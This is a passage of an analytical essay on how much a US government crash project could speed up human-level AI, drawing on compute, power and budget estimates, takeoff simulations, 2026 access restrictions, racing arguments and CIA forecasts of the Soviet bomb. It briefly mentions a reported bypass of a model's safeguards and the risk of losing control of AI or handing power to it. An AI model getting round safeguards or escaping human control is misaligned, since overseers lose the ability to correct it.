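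A nine-month training run would perform 2.7 times as many operations as a 100-day run, but the model would be ready nearly six months later. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods and still finish first.

### The power estimate

Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW of electricity, slightly more than the world's largest nuclear plant can supply. The true figure is probably much higher.

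An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kW, so 27 million H100s would need about 34 GW, or 38 GW with a tenth more for cooling and other overheads. Most of the project's chips would be newer and more efficient, which might halve this to around 19 GW. Berg and Ho's estimate is only 7.4 GW, apparently because they multiplied by the 40% utilisation rate, the share of their top speed that chips reach during training. But a chip waiting for data still uses a good deal of electricity. Without the utilisation rate, their estimate would be 18.5 GW.

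Epoch AI reports that data centres typically use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, which here would mean 11 to 15 GW. The project would still need enough connections and generators to meet peak demand.

Berg and Ho thought that 8.8 GW of new gas-fired plants, due in 2027, could run the whole project, but these would cover less than half of the 18.5 GW. The country could probably supply the rest, since Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027 even without a government project. The project could also afford the plants. Berg and Ho priced theirs at about $8 billion, and two and a half times that would still be less than a tenth of one year's budget.

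The higher figure is too large for a single site. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028, and the project would need seven data centres of that size training one model. Google has already trained a model across several data centres, so this is possible in principle, but the project would also have to test it at this scale before the main run could begin.

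### Companies already spend more than the Manhattan Project

Private companies have passed the budget of Berg and Ho's hypothetical project. American investment in AI data centres, their hardware and their networks reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is a little over $400 billion a year, and three and a half times the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. The estimate is approximate because Epoch AI counts all computer spending above the 2015 to 2022 trend as AI spending, which may include some ordinary office equipment. Even if a third of the total were wrongly counted, the rest would exceed NASA's share of GDP at the height of Apollo.

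Worldwide spending is larger still, at close to $1 trillion a year according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the five largest American cloud and internet companies alone expect to spend more than that in 2027.

Single corporate projects now match historical state programmes in scale. In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced Stargate, with a commitment of $500 billion over four years and a target of 10 GW by 2029 (*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, 2026). Spending $125 billion a year on Stargate would match the Manhattan Project's peak spending as a share of GDP. Its first large site, in Abilene, Texas, will cost about $32 billion and need as much electricity as Seattle.

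Companies may not spend all they announce, though, and some of their targets are hard to believe. In March 2026, Tesla, SpaceX and xAI announced Terafab, a joint plan to make enough chips each year for more than a terawatt of AI computing. All US power plants together generate only about half a terawatt on average.

Actual chip purchases are better evidence, and they have run ahead of Berg and Ho's projection. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.6-fold in 2026, it would reach around 52 million by the end of the year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, so the country should have roughly 37 million by then. Berg and Ho projected 27 million by the end of 2027, partly because they left out Google's chips. The hardware for their 2 × 10²⁹ run therefore probably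 exists already, but it is spread among dozens of owners who are using it for other things.

The industry is spending money on the scale of a crash project, but it is organised very differently. OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and they used much of their share to serve customers. The remainder of the world's total went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image generators and many other uses.

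### What a state could still add

Money is the least useful thing a government could bring at present, because it would mostly replace what investors are still willing to lend. Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) traced nearly $50 billion of loans for a data-centre programme that Anthropic announced when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. The lenders and Broadcom described their largest deal as the first in a series that could support more than 20 GW through 2028. Financing could still become a problem, since the big cloud companies' investment was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in late 2026. If investors lost confidence, a government that kept paying might save years.

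Suppose a government added $125 billion a year to the $1 trillion that companies already spend, and prices stayed the same. The world would have 12.5% more chips, which under the rule would bring human-level AI four to seven weeks sooner.

Giving the same money to one developer would do far more. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, so an extra $125 billion would raise its budget 3.5-fold, the same increase as merging all five developers. At unchanged prices, this would save eleven months. But OpenAI would have to outbid other buyers for the chips. If that doubled the price of all its computing, J would fall to 1.75 and the saving to five months. A federal buyer would also join a long queue. When the Genesis Mission began, Tom's Hardware pointed out that customers had already reserved most chip and data-centre capacity for several years.

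Consolidation is therefore the strongest measure available in the short run, but companies are already doing some of it, so the longer a state waits, the less it can add by consolidating. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. In a scenario from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power, grow a third faster than everyone else, and have about 80% within five years. If each then held 40%, a government that seized every AI chip on Earth would have only 2.5 times as much computing power as either company.

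Over a longer period, a state could pay for chip factories before anyone is sure of the demand, which companies have been reluctant to do. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had set off the AI boom. They remember earlier gluts, and TSMC's chief executive has admitted he is "very nervous" about whether demand for AI will last. A government that promised to buy the output for ten years would remove most of that risk.

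This would raise g rather than J, so the benefit would grow with time. However, factories that a government ordered in early 2027 would not start producing chips until about 2029 to 2031. A forecaster who expects human-level AI by then can ignore them, but for one whose median is in the 2040s, building them may be the most important thing a state could do.

Growth in computing power will probably slow without a project's help. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, they could keep quadrupling their computing power each year only if total investment more than doubled annually. Starting from $1 trillion, that would soon be impossible unless AI made the economy grow much faster. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year rather than fourfold, a given J saves about 50% more time, though J will probably have shrunk by then.

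### From more computing power to human-level AI

By a rough conversion using the Epoch Capabilities Index, an eleven-month head start in computing power would equal about seven months of progress toward human-level AI. At 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, 3.5 times as much compute would add about 8 points. The best models have lately gained 14 points a year from all causes, including better algorithms. By the same conversion, the two-year head start in Berg and Ho's headline would equal about fifteen months of progress.

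This conversion leaves out the help that extra chips would give to research on algorithms. On the other hand, it assumes that the leading developer would keep improving its algorithms at the same rate during a merger, which is optimistic when five companies have just lost their independence.

Extrapolating computing power also can't give a date for human-level AI. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which relies entirely on this method, acknowledges the limit. Its forecasts cover tasks on which AI has already begun to improve with scale. They exclude general intelligence, because current benchmarks may omit the things that AI finds hardest, and more computing power may not fix those. The report gave proving a substantial new mathematical theorem without help as an example of a task with little sign of progress. AI has since proved several famous ones. Such gaps can evidently close fast, but the trend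 in computing power didn't show when this one would.

If the remaining gap is mainly a matter of scale, merging the five developers could save close to the full eleven months. If an idea is missing, the merged project would have 3.5 times as many chips to search for it. With an exponent of 0.4, the Stockfish estimate for extra experiments, the search would go about 1.7 times as fast, but it still couldn't save more than the eleven-month head start. If the system lacks something like experience of managing a project for a year, which it can acquire or demonstrate only by spending the year, extra chips would save almost no time.

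## What simulations say about speeding up and slowing down

An eleven-month head start in computing power equals about seven months of progress only if the extra chips don't speed up research on algorithms. AI systems now do part of that research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe AI as an increasingly integral part of the research pipeline at leading companies. If better AI speeds up work on its own successor, a modest government push might have a large effect. Simulations are the main way to check whether it would.

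### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project released its AI Futures Model in December 2025 and has revised it several times since. It simulates one leading company, which has chips, human researchers and AI systems that do some of the researchers' work. The company uses these to run experiments and find better algorithms, which raise effective compute by getting more out of each training operation. A model trained with more effective compute is better at research, so the next round of experiments achieves more.

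*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides AI progress into stages. AI first takes over the company's coding until it is an Automated Coder. It then improves at research taste (choosing good directions and experiments, and learning from the results) until it is a Superhuman AI Researcher and the company no longer needs human researchers. The model then estimates, very roughly, when AI would become TED-AI, which matches top experts in other fields too. Forecasters call the period of rapid progress after the Automated Coder "takeoff".

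The loop is limited because ideas get harder to find, as in the research production function, and because experiments need chips. Once coding takes almost no time, better coding hardly helps, because the company is waiting for experiments to finish. Progress can then keep accelerating without more chips only if research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In some simulations AI goes from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months, and in others progress stalls until the company gets more computing power.

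In 2026 the developers added another limit. A new algorithm now helps only after the company has trained a model with it, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

### A version simple enough to work by hand

The developers also use a version with only three inputs. It tracks coding speed-up, the number of times faster a company's programmers work because they have AI. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so this version subtracts one and assumes that the remainder doubles every d months:

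Months to Automated Coder = d × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) / (speed-up now − 1))

In mid-2026 Daniel Kokotajlo estimated the speed-up at 2 and the speed-up needed for an Automated Coder at 20. He also estimated that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every 5 months. It would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around spring 2028.

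If a crash project cut the doubling time to 4 months, the same 4.25 doublings would take 17 months instead of 21, saving about 4 months. If the project took a year to organise, only about 9 of the 21 months would be left when it began, and it would save less than 2 months.

There is little evidence for the inputs. METR found that AI sped programmers up by a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2, although it thinks these figures are too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated an average speed-up of 4 in April 2026. Their answers over the previous seven months imply that the part of the speed-up above 1 was doubling every two months, or about every three and a half months after allowing for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought the pace was slower.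 The full model usually gives a speed-up of 32 for an Automated Coder, but he thought 20 was more realistic.

The table shows the effect of changing Kokotajlo's inputs one at a time. The last column shows how much time a crash project would save if it made every doubling a fifth shorter from the start.

| Input changed | Months to Automated Coder | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 4 |
| Speed-up now is 1.04 | 44 | 9 |
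| Speed-up now is 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | 3 |
| Speed-up needed is 32 | 25 | 5 |

The project shortens the remaining time by a fifth, so it looks most useful to people who expect a longer wait because they think AI has barely begun to help programmers.

### Simulated delays

The full model has mostly been used to test ways of slowing AI down. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying pretraining of its next model by six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei suggested that the law should require such a wait, perhaps starting at 60 to 90 days.

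Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, simulated all three. The six-week delay pushed dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can start the run with better algorithms. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes for a company that resumes large training runs after a pause. The company might continue at its old rate, so that a six-week pause sets it back six weeks, or it might catch up with where it would have been. The simulated delay is close to full catch-up, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates it.

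The two waiting periods cost more.

| Waiting period | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions, and the figures for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that it applies to every small improvement in a model. A wait has a larger effect than postponing a single training run because it recurs with each new model. It delays a Superhuman AI Researcher by about its length and TED-AI by nearly twice that, probably because AI does more of the research in the later stage.

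Limits on research computing power could have larger effects. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring companies to use 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave 5% for making models more capable, and the proposal assumes that the safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% would. For a company that had been using half its chips for research and training, as OpenAI did in 2025, the rule would amount to a fivefold cut, from 50% to effectively 10%.

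In a modified version of the model, a tenfold cut in the company's computing power would make it take about six times as long to get from one milestone to the next, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. But this simulation holds computing power constant, both with and without the cut. If computing power kept growing fourfold a year, the company would make up a tenfold loss in 20 months. It would then have as much computing power as before the cut, plus whatever its researchers had learned since, so the cut could never delay it by more than 20 months. For the fivefold cut, the limit is 14 months.

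Under an alternative in the same proposal, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Compared with limits on computing power, this would allow faster progress at first and slower progress later, because using older models would slow research only a little while people do most of it, but much more once AI does.

### Slower growth in computing power

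In simulations, delays reach years when computing power grows more slowly for a long time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies this with a separate model, using METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes people. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months, while computing power for research and training also grew exponentially.

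The model combines these trends with Jones's research production function and treats computing power for experiments as the only research input. The time horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of computing power, so if computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

A test of part of the model compared larger and smaller versions of two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers had used the same methods with different amounts of computing power. A straight line with the same slope for every family and benchmark explained about 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. This supports the model, but the test covered only two families, and the largest versions did slightly worse than the line predicts.

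Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending plans, under which growth in its computing power slows from about 2028. They projected that this slowdown would delay the first AI able to complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth has slowed.

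By the same calculation, a state that prevented this slowdown would bring those two milestones forward by four and seven years. This is the best argument in any of the simulations for building chip factories early. But the dates now look too late. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because of faster progress. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, AI researchers also cannot make up for missing chips. In most runs of the AI Futures Model, by contrast, the majority of progress comes from better software.

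Their model also estimates the effect of merging the five leading developers. If the merged project used 3.5 times as much computing power for both training and experiments, it would eventually gain the full eleven months. By the earlier conversion, seven of those months would come from the larger training run itself. The other four would follow as researchers ran more experiments and found better algorithms.

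Shortening the doubling time is harder. If coding speed-up followed the same rule as the time horizon, cutting its doubling time from five months to four would require computing power to grow 5.7-fold a year instead of fourfold, which a merger could not achieve.

### Why a speed-up need not mirror a slow-down

None of these simulations merges companies or gives one of them many more chips, so a forecaster has to estimate the speedup from the simulated delays. If a tenfold cut in computing power makes progress six times slower, and the same relationship holds for increases, 3.5 times the chips would make progress about 2.7 times as fast. The AI Futures Project has used 18 months as an example of the time from Automated Coder to TED-AI. At that speed, a merger would shorten this to about seven months if nobody got any new chips.

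Most of this large effect comes from holding the number of chips fixed, rather than from the feedback loop. The leading company would actually keep buying chips, and after eleven months it would have as many as the merged project started with. It would also have done eleven more months of research than the project had at its start. The project therefore could not get more than eleven months ahead, however much AI sped up research, unless it also had far more staff than the company would have hired by then.

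The feedback loop makes those eleven months more valuable, because a project with that lead during takeoff might have a far more capable system than its rivals. That difference matters to people worried about an arms race, but it doesn't change the date by more than eleven months.

Some of the simulated delays also have no equivalent speedup. A government can make companies wait before they use a new model for research, but it can't shorten a wait that is already zero. It could persuade Anthropic to drop its newly adopted delays, which by Lifland's estimates would recover a few days for the pretraining run and about four weeks for TED-AI. Starting a pretraining run six weeks early would probably gain little more than a few days, because the company would have to use older algorithms.

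Even when research effort can rise or fall by the same factor, the rise saves less time than the fall adds, because a speedup can save no more than the time remaining, while a delay has no such limit. In the earlier example of a six-year project with no serial bottlenecks and an exponent of 0.5, ten times the research effort saved 4.1 years, but a tenth of the effort would add 13.

Adding computing power also takes longer than removing it. A company could switch off most of its research chips within a day. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the time to buy tens of thousands of chips at very roughly half a year, and a crash project would want millions. The project would then have to train a new model before the extra chips improved its AI researchers. In Kokotajlo's example, a year spent on this would use up more than half the time left before an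 Automated Coder.

### How far to trust the results

The model's developers say that only some of its inputs come from data and the rest are "intuitive guesses". Their guesses can differ widely. The early version set the requirement for an Automated Coder as a time horizon. Lifland thought it would need to be about 125 years, according to a reader's comment that the AI Futures Project confirmed, while Kokotajlo thought three years would be enough. At 5.5 months per doubling, going from a three-year horizon to a 125-year one would take about two and a half years.

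Small changes in such guesses move the forecast a lot. In the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time and lowered his required time horizon from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Together with new data, these changes moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

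Changes in a model's design can matter even more. The December 2025 version put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's previous model did, mainly because it treated AI's effect on research differently. An older simulation, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, originally gave 2040 for AGI, but with recent data on chips and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

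The simulated delays may still be more reliable than the dates. Each delay is the difference between two runs with the same inputs, so a mistake that makes both runs a year too early may largely cancel out. Mistakes about takeoff speed, one of the things forecasters know least about, won't cancel out, because a waiting period adds more delay when takeoff is fast.

The model's developers use an accelerating time-horizon trend because they reason that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the horizon must go to infinity. A physicist who commented on the model objected that a finite system will always have a finite horizon, and that a horizon of about ten years would already exceed the uninterrupted programming a person does in a career. Kokotajlo accepted that a steady exponential trend with a lower required horizon was also reasonable, and the model lets users choose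 such a trend. The newer method based on coding speed-up depends much less on this choice.

The results of these models also depend on how much AI already speeds up research, and Google gave two rather different accounts of this within two months. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of it. On November 29, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports his statement alongside figures from the October report. AI was writing more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or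 contributions from people.

Both accounts could be true, because faster coding shortens only the part of research that is spent coding. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time in a research project and experiments and decisions take the rest. Doubling the speed of coding would make the project 1.18 times as fast. Even a twentyfold speed-up, Kokotajlo's figure for an Automated Coder, would make it only 1.4 times as fast. A company also has some reason to play down acceleration in a safety report and to play it up in an interview.

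Other evidence is also mixed. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, which suggests that the feedback loop from AI to faster AI development is already strong at one company. But Epoch AI concluded that AI could not yet automate its organisation after giving six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research articles.

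The October report is the more careful of Google's two statements because it assesses the whole research process instead of relying on one person's impression. If it is right, AI can write most of a laboratory's code without bringing human-level AI much closer, and a crash project would gain more from extra chips for experiments than from extra programmers.

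## What secrecy and central control do to speed and to forecasts

A government running a crash project would control its chips and staff, and could also decide which experiments to run, who may see the results and what outsiders learn. Those decisions could speed up or slow down research, and they would make human-level AI harder to forecast.

### What central control could save

The leading American AI companies train separate models and repeat many of one another's experiments. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, describe technical secrets that one expert could pass to another in ten minutes, saving billions of dollars and months of experiments. Each company presumably has some secrets that its rivals lack, and a merger would immediately let all their researchers use all of them.

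Some of this sharing already happens. Harris and Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists and found that leaks were extremely common. They were hearing about companies' confidential training runs as early as 2020. Findings spread when people change jobs or talk to friends, so a merger would often spread them only a few months sooner.

A government could also give the project priority for grid connections and permits as well as chips. Harris and Harris concluded that the Department of Energy would probably have to oversee it, because the department has experience with supercomputers, power and secure research. But most of the energy, defence and security specialists they spoke to, including some in government, doubted that the government could manage the project well day to day. Harris and Harris therefore want officials to supervise it and handle its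 security while the companies do the research.

Their main argument for a national project is security. They believe Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and that the United States has no real lead until it stops the theft. Their project would secure American research before advancing it, so it might fall behind the companies' existing schedule at first. Much of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and they blacked out parts of the published report, so outsiders can't easily check it.

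### What secrecy could cost

A secret project might lose many of the people it needs. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at leading American laboratories come from abroad. Several intelligence professionals said the ordinary Top Secret clearance process was too slow.

Suppose a project permanently lost half its researchers. If people account for a third of research effort and computing power for the rest, effort would fall to 79% of its old level. With an exponent of 0.5, research would go 89% as fast, so 24 months of work would take 27. If chips could not make up for missing people at all, effort would fall by half and the work would take 34 months. That ten-month loss would cancel most of the eleven months that merging the five leading developers could save. Both estimates are based on researchers being interchangeable, and losing a few of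 the most inventive could delay the work further.

A project would probably keep more than half of these researchers. Harris and Harris want to expand an existing programme that lets national laboratories hire foreigners, and they think many of the best researchers would accept surveillance and a remote site because they see the work as a calling. But some may not want to join a race. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to help build the tools for slowing AI development.

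Those who stayed might know less about one another's work. Groves tried to limit what each person on the Manhattan Project knew to what their own job required. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled a group at Los Alamos who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and solved three problems in nine months. Once they were allowed to know, they invented better procedures and solved nine in three months. This is one man's memory of one small group, but people working on AI may also need to know about more than their own part of a project. For example, an engineer diagnosing a failed training run may need to know about the data, the algorithm and the chips.

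Security could also limit the size of a training run. Intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that links between distant data centres would be too vulnerable, even over dedicated fibre. Yet the largest run Berg and Ho considered would need about seven of the biggest planned data centres working together. Until someone builds a much larger site, a project may have to choose between the tightest security and the largest run.

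After a merger, researchers could also try fewer ideas. If five companies each had an independent 30% chance of finding a missing idea in a given year, the chance that at least one found it would be 83%. A single project with one research plan would need far better odds than any one company to match that. The real companies use similar methods, so their chances are not independent and a merger would reduce the odds by less. A project could also keep rival teams, as the Manhattan Project did, but it would then duplicate more work.

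### The restrictions of summer 2026

In 2026 the US government took some control over frontier AI without pooling the companies' resources or paying for their research. The immediate cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to roughly 50 organisations in April and widened access to 200 in June, according to the legal news site Mondaq. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

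Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic believed officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but it considered the bypass minor.

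On June 26 the government let a small group of cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again. That day OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved, and said that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on June 30, Fortune (2026) reported. By July 8, OpenAI had permission to release GPT-5.6 broadly, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

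The public lost access to Fable 5 for about 18 days and waited about 12 days for GPT-5.6. The delay to research was probably much shorter, because OpenAI could keep using its model internally. The order to Anthropic was more disruptive, since it stopped some of the company's researchers from using its best models. But even if all research at Anthropic had stopped, the company would have lost only about 18 days.

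A longer review, or one that also covered internal use, could matter much more. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, making a company wait 14 days before using each new model for research delayed TED-AI by about four weeks. The rules could still move that way. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, found that officials were choosing which companies could use new models early, although a White House official denied that the government approves releases. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration reportedly finished its review framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, considers the system to be licensing in practice, though it isn't called that.

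### How rivals might respond

Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that an American project would use too much power to hide. They expect China to learn of it from the start, speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American effort. As possible evidence, they cite an AI investment of about $275 billion that China announced within days of Stargate. But that figure adjusts for China's lower prices and is about twice the sum at market exchange rates. A plan of that size was also probably well under way before Chinese officials heard of Stargate.

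The early Cold War offers better evidence. Drawing on declassified documents, Burr (2009) explains that Soviet leaders kept their atomic bomb secret partly to avoid prompting the Americans to speed up. In September 1949, President Truman revealed the first Soviet test, and the shock helped produce NSC 68, an April 1950 report that called for a huge increase in US military spending.

| Rival's response | Likely effect on the date of the first human-level AI anywhere |
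|---|---|
| Starts its own crash project | Earlier, because either project could finish first |
| Steals models or methods | Little change at first, but the leader loses its head start |
| Sabotages the project | Later, by weeks for a spoiled training run or longer for wrecked power equipment |
| Agrees to a treaty | Later, for as long as the treaty limits both sides |

If the American project has a 50% chance of success by 2030 and a Chinese counter-project has an independent 20% chance, there is a 60% chance that at least one succeeds. In reality both would face many of the same technical obstacles, so the counter-project would add less than ten percentage points.

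Theft and sabotage could happen together. Harris and Harris describe a scenario in which China steals a nearly finished American model, disrupts the laboratory that built it and completes the work itself. Human-level AI might then arrive at about the same time as it would have otherwise, but in China. China could also cause delays without attacking anyone, because it makes many of the generators, transformers and other parts that American data centres need. It could lengthen delivery times and blame ordinary shortages.

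### Racing and deterrence

The usual argument for racing treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In one version, two countries get 3 points each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Both therefore race, although both would do better if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that these numbers are wrong because racing endangers the winner too. They accept, for the sake of argument, that advanced AI may come soon and may let one country dominate the others. But a country that hurries is more likely to lose control of its AI, and a frightened rival might start a war to stop it. The people who control the AI might also misuse it. Rapid change could disrupt society until it collapsed, or competition could lead people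 to gradually hand over power to AI. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so a reader who rejects one still has to consider the others. As an illustration, if each of the five had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23%.

If these risks made racing alone worth less than 3 points, a country would do better to hold back whenever it expected its rival to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against a rival who is certain to race. But they think such certainty is implausible, and that a country can influence its rival's choice through cooperation or deterrence.

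They also give reasons to move fast. Advanced AI could cure diseases, and researchers may need more capable models to learn how to control them. Harris and Harris add that a large American lead would leave more time to work on control. The case against racing is weakest where neither country can tell whether the other is holding back. According to Harris and Harris, no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and the technology for checking compliance was still years away.

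In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI, even without mutual trust. If one state tried, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, first by spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. Each state would know this, so none would try. They call this balance Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and they argue against an AI Manhattan Project because they think rivals would notice it and refuse to tolerate it.

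A crash project would save little or no time if rivals prevented or disrupted it. But the threat of disruption works only if rivals can tell roughly how close the project is to success. A state that thinks its rival is four years from success may wait too long to act, and one that overestimates its rival's progress may attack for no reason. American intelligence underestimated how close the Soviet Union was to an atomic bomb.

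### How American intelligence dated the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Declassified estimates show when American analysts had expected it.

| Estimate | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | Not given separately | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951 | Not given, but doubtful before 1953 |
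| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memo to Truman, gave mid-1950 as the first date at which a Soviet bomb was even "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviets tested a bomb about fourteen months after the memo, which was about ten months before the earliest date and nearly four years before the most probable one. Analysts were still repeating mid-1953 on September 20, 1949, three weeks after the test.

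The error came mainly from underestimating the Soviet Union's uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's rich ore, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, explains that analysts did not know about usable deposits in the Ural Mountains. They also expected Western export controls to keep the Soviet programme short of equipment.

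The CIA had evidence that should have corrected this. From late 1946, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Analysts saw that this pointed to two large reactors, but they trusted their theory that the Soviet Union had too little ore to supply them over this direct measurement of what the programme was using.

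The analysts also used the American project as a timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviet Union had at best a small trial reactor, like the one Fermi's team had started in December 1942. The Americans had needed 31 months to get from that reactor to a bomb, so the analysts gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb.

With this timetable, analysts who had known when the first Soviet reactor started would have forecast the bomb to within about a month. The reactor actually started in December 1946, and the first test followed 32 months later. Steury nevertheless considers the timetable invalid because it left out several Soviet advantages. Soviet scientists had American secrets from spies, which Burr says saved them a year or two, as well as help from German scientists and proof that a bomb would work. The timetable's accuracy may be partly luck, since these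 advantages could have made up for poorer ore and war damage.

A lack of evidence misled them again in 1949, though it meant very little in a country as secretive as Stalin's Soviet Union. A State Department note attached to the July estimate reports "not even low grade rumors" that the Soviet Union was making or buying graphite pure enough for a reactor. It adds that a programme relying only on heavy-water reactors could not produce a bomb before mid-1951. The note did not rule out a graphite reactor, and one had in fact made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb.

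### What the two dates were for

The same State Department note explains why the estimates included an earliest date. Military planners used the estimates and put "a premium on being safe", so they assumed the Soviet Union would solve its remaining problems reasonably quickly. The most probable date was the analysts' best guess. Giving both dates was sensible, because people building air defences need to prepare for an early bomb even if it is unlikely.

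But the analysts gave no probabilities. "Remotely possible" could mean a chance of one in ten or one in a thousand, so nobody could tell afterwards how wrong they had been. One senator called the forecast a very bad mistake, and it was if judged by the most probable date. CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told Congress that the error was only "a few months", which was roughly true of the earliest date. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949), a memo from that October, also begins by comparing the test with mid-1950.

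Readers may also have remembered only the later date. In a 1966 article in the CIA's journal on how the test was detected, Northrup and Rock describe an intelligence chief who complained that the December 1947 estimate would lull people into a false sense of security. When the first radioactive sample arrived one weekend in September, a chart in the detection centre still showed 1953 as the most likely year.

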